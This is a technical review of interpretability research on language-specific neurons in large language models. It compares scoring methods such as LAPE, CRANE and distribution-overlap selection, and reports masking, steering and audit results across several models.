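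Masking LAPE's English neurons hardly changed the English score, while masking random neurons lowered it by 3.3 points. LAPE leaves out neurons that are active in every language, and a general knowledge test may depend mostly on those. But the drop from masking random neurons is puzzling. With the usual settings, LAPE selects about 95 English neurons out of roughly 352,000 in this model, and masking 95 random neurons would be unlikely to lower the score that much. Either the LAPE set was much larger than usual or the two sets were not actually the same size.

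CRANE's neurons mattered much more, but they were not clearly specific to a language. Masking its English neurons also lowered the Vietnamese score from 0.3722 to 0.2811. Guessing gives 0.25, so the model lost about 53 per cent of its advantage over guessing in English and 75 per cent in Vietnamese. The Vietnamese neurons are more convincing as a language-specific set, because masking them removed the whole advantage in Vietnamese and about half of it in English. Masking the Chinese neurons hurt Vietnamese more than Chinese, and this set scored below random neurons on LangSpec-F1. Each language also had a different test, which may partly explain the differences between languages.

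It is also unclear how much of CRANE's effect comes from tracing relevance back from the output. Dividing all of a neuron's relevance values by 1,000 leaves their kurtosis unchanged, so a neuron with tiny but occasionally unusual relevance can outrank one that contributes a lot to every prediction.

When Le and Li masked the same neurons in the chat version of the model, masking the Vietnamese set lowered the Vietnamese score from 0.4067 to 0.2867. Masking the English set lowered the English score by only 3.1 points but the Vietnamese score by 7.0.

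### Activation scores that predict damage

Other research has found large, specific effects with neurons selected by activation alone. In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) studied three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and four kinds of text: English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. They divided each neuron's average absolute activation on one kind of text by the sum of its averages on all four. For each kind, they masked the 2 per cent of neurons with the highest share, excluding from selection a small group that is extremely active on all kinds of text.

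They compared each model's loss with the selected neurons masked to its loss with the same number of random neurons masked. On the matching kind of text, the loss per token was higher by an average of 1.82, 2.19 and 3.37 nats in the three models, which multiplies perplexity by roughly 6, 9 and 29. On the other kinds of text, the average difference was close to zero.

This contradicts the idea that activations can't identify the neurons a model needs for a language. Le and Li found little effect from the neurons LAPE selected, even when GPT-4o rated the model's written answers to open questions. The results may differ because Armstrong and colleagues used another activation score and masked thousands of neurons per language.

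The same method was much less successful for school and university subjects. A probe could identify the subject of a question with over 85 per cent accuracy, but no neuron had more than 60 per cent of its activation in one of the four subject groups. Armstrong and colleagues call the damage from masking the neurons it selected flat, but the average loss was up to 2.4 times as large for the matching subject group as for the others. This shows some specificity, though far less than for languages, where the ratio was at least 37.

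Even neurons with a clear preference can serve another purpose. Masking the code neurons lowered accuracy on English math word problems by 16 to 24 points more than masking random neurons did.

### Important neurons without a language preference

Most of the neurons LAPE selects are in the first and last layers. Tang and colleagues suggest that early layers convert different languages into a shared representation and that late layers convert it back. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) looked for neurons that do this conversion by scoring each neuron on how far its output moves the model's internal representation towards the average representation of English and the input language.

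In LLaMA3-8B, most of the neurons that moved representations towards this shared average had little preference for a language. For the top 1,000, the correlation ratio between activation and language, which runs from 0 to 1, averaged only 0.03 for Dutch and Italian. Yet on questions that the model had answered fairly well, switching off these neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the total, lowered the average score from 0.64 to 0.23 in Dutch and to 0.15 in Italian. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it by no more than 0.04.

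A score based on language preference would miss most of these neurons. But the experiment doesn't prove that failed conversion caused the damage. The score used to select them tends to pick neurons with large outputs, and removing neurons with equally large outputs but no role in conversion might do similar harm.

### An audit of 17 models

The strongest evidence that results depend on the score comes from Wu, Zhao and Chen's *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (August 2026). They tested four claims inspired by neuroscience in 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters.

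For languages, they used 44 matched sentences in Chinese and English, 32 to rank neurons and 12 to test them. They set the top neurons for one language to zero and checked whether the loss rose more in that language than in the other. When they ranked neurons by gradient times activation, zeroing the Chinese neurons raised the loss significantly more in Chinese than in English in all 17 models, but zeroing the English neurons raised it significantly more in English in only five.

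In nine of the models, they also ranked neurons by how much their activation differed between the languages. With this ranking, the effect was significant in seven of the nine models for Chinese and in seven for English. Tracing importance back from the output therefore worked better for Chinese, but the activation-based ranking succeeded for English in more models. With twelve test sentences, the result for any one model is very uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain an effect for Chinese in all 17.

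Wu and colleagues also add the two specific effects together, and the sum was significantly positive in every model. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing Chinese neurons raised the loss by 8.8 more in Chinese than in English, while removing English neurons raised it by 4.2 more in Chinese. The sum is positive (8.8 − 4.2 = 4.6) even though the English neurons were more important for Chinese than for English.

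The specific effects can have a positive sum even if no neurons are specialised. Suppose all damage raises the loss twice as much on Chinese as on English. If removing the Chinese neurons raises the Chinese loss by 6 and the English loss by 3, and removing the English neurons raises them by 2 and 1, the specific effects are 3 for Chinese and −1 for English, which add up to 2. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because in one example from Llama-3.1-8B, removing Chinese neurons raised the loss by 10.7 nats per token in a Chinese sentence and 0.5 in an English one.

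The audit also shows how much selection can inflate a score. In a representative model, the neurons most selective for concepts such as Paris had a d′ of about 6 on the data used to select them but only about 2 on new data. For several concepts, the d′ on new data was below the level Wu and colleagues found for made-up concepts. Forcing the most selective neuron to be active made the text worse without introducing the concept, while adding a pattern of activity across many neurons did introduce it.

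In a third test, Wu and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to numbers from 1 to 40. When they ranked neurons by their linear correlation with the number, they found only neurons whose activation steadily rises or falls. A neuron that responds most strongly to 20 has a correlation near zero, because its activation rises up to 20 and then falls. When they ranked neurons by how well a curve fitted their activations, they found neurons that prefer a particular number, which the first ranking had missed, in every model. These neurons made up as much as 43 per cent of the top 30 in some models and none of it in others.

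Some of these neurons responded similarly to "17" and "seventeen". In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the average correlation between a neuron's responses to numbers written as digits and as words was 0.59 to 0.70, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons. So these neurons seem to respond partly to the number itself, not only to how it is written.

Measurement choices also affected the results on steering, which adds a concept's activation pattern to the model. Steering seemed to have a larger effect in larger models, but the same nominal strength changed the activations by 12 to 27 per cent of their size, depending on the model. After Wu and colleagues corrected for this and used separate concepts to choose the layer and strength, the trend was no longer significant, although they could not rule out a moderate increase. The only finding that held in all 17 models without such complications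 was that a probe can read a city's latitude and longitude from the activations, though this does not show that the models use the information.

### Comparing whole distributions of activations

LAPE counts only how often an activation is positive. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), published in September, keeps the activation-based approach but compares all of a neuron's values. For two languages k and k′, it computes the overlap between the distributions of activations v:

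overlap = ∫ min(p_k(v), p_k′(v)) dv

The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that share no values. The overlap is only 0.32 for the two groups of inputs to the invented unit V, but LAPE would miss this unit because it is always on.

The method then divides the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other is as small as possible. If this overlap is low enough, it assigns the neuron to the smaller group. Neurons for a single language show four patterns:

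- The activation is positive only for the target language.
- The activation is negative only for the target language.
- The activation is positive for all languages but clearly different for the target language.
- The activation is negative for all languages but clearly different for the target language.

Counting positive activations can detect only the first pattern. The others are possible because many current models use the SiLU activation function, which outputs small negative numbers for negative inputs.

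The researchers tested the neurons by replacing their activations with the average for the other languages. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on Wikipedia text, averaged over seven languages.

| Selected by | Neurons | Rise in loss, target language | Rise in loss, other languages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPE only | 3,598 | 0.103 | 0.021 | 5 |
| Both methods | 989 | 0.265 | 0.001 | 203 |
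| New method only | 1,983 | 0.295 | 0.004 | 75 |

Neurons selected by both methods were the most specific, and the same was true in a second model, SmolLM3-3B. The exact ratios are unreliable because their denominators are close to zero. The neurons that only the new method selected did slightly more total damage, but there were twice as many of them. Most of the neurons LAPE selected were much less effective.

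The choice of replacement value could have favoured the new method, because the method selects neurons whose activations differ most between languages and the test shifts their activations by that difference. As a control, the researchers shifted the activations of random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. This raised the loss in the target language by 0.013, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons, so the size of the shift doesn't explain the result.

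Changing the new method's neurons also lowered accuracy on Belebele in the target language by an average of 4.94 points, compared with 2.75 for LAPE's neurons. On mathematics problems, the losses were 9.44 and 6.96 points. Other languages lost less than 1 point on average. LAPE's neurons were therefore more important here than in Le and Li's experiment, which used an older model and set activations to zero.

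The new method also found English neurons that LAPE had missed. Changing LAPE's English neurons had no measurable effect on English text, while changing the new method's English neurons raised the loss by 1.47. Between 63 and 72 per cent of these neurons had a negative average on English text. Using the negative neurons to switch the model from English to another language worked 75 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for LAPE's neurons.

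For Chinese, the method found almost no single-language neurons, and changing them raised the loss by only 0.01. Most of the neurons it linked to Chinese were also linked to other languages. Changing 232 neurons shared by Chinese and Japanese raised the loss by 1.24 in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese. Researchers who looked only for single-language neurons would have wrongly concluded that few neurons matter for Chinese.

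The results also depend on where researchers record the activation. In these models, a neuron's output, which the next step of the model receives, is the product of two numbers, and LAPE uses only the first. When the researchers used the product to select and change neurons, LAPE's ratio fell from 22.8 to 3.9 and the new method's from 273.7 to 97.2.

These results show that some of LAPE's failures come from its narrow definition of activity, not from relying on activations as such. But the study did not compare the new method with CRANE or gradient times activation. The overlap also does not account for outgoing weights, so the method could still select a neuron that has little effect on later layers.

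### Combining preference and effect

A score can also require evidence of both preference and effect. In *Neural FOXP2*, Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) look for ways to make Hindi or Spanish the default language of LLaMA-3 8B. They score features instead of neurons, using an autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of features of which only a few are active at a time. For each feature, they compute

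score = max(selectivity, 0) × max(lift, 0)

Selectivity is the difference between the feature's average on prompts in the target language and its average on matching English prompts, divided by the sum of the two standard deviations. Lift is how much more probable words in the target language become, relative to English words, in the first three steps of the answer when the feature is increased slightly.

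A feature with a selectivity of 3 and no lift scores 0, so a strong preference can't make up for a lack of effect. One with a selectivity of 0.5 and a lift of 0.1 scores 0.05. The lift takes later layers into account, but requires a separate run for every feature, prompt and strength. Like the expert units that Suau and colleagues studied, a feature that can induce a language may be dispensable because other features duplicate it.

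Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, address duplicates by grouping neurons that are influential together unusually often. They use gradient times activation to find the most influential neurons in Llama-3.1-8B for each of ten million prompts. One group of six neurons in six layers makes the model choose a word that begins with a vowel after "an".

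Removing any one of these six neurons did almost no damage, but removing all six usually changed the prediction substantially. Removing six random neurons rarely had this effect. Keeping these six, plus four generally active neurons, while removing all the others of their kind in the same layers left most predictions nearly unchanged.

Few predictions depend so clearly on groups this small. Using groups of up to 128 neurons, Shilov and colleagues could account for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 per cent of new prompts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3 per cent.
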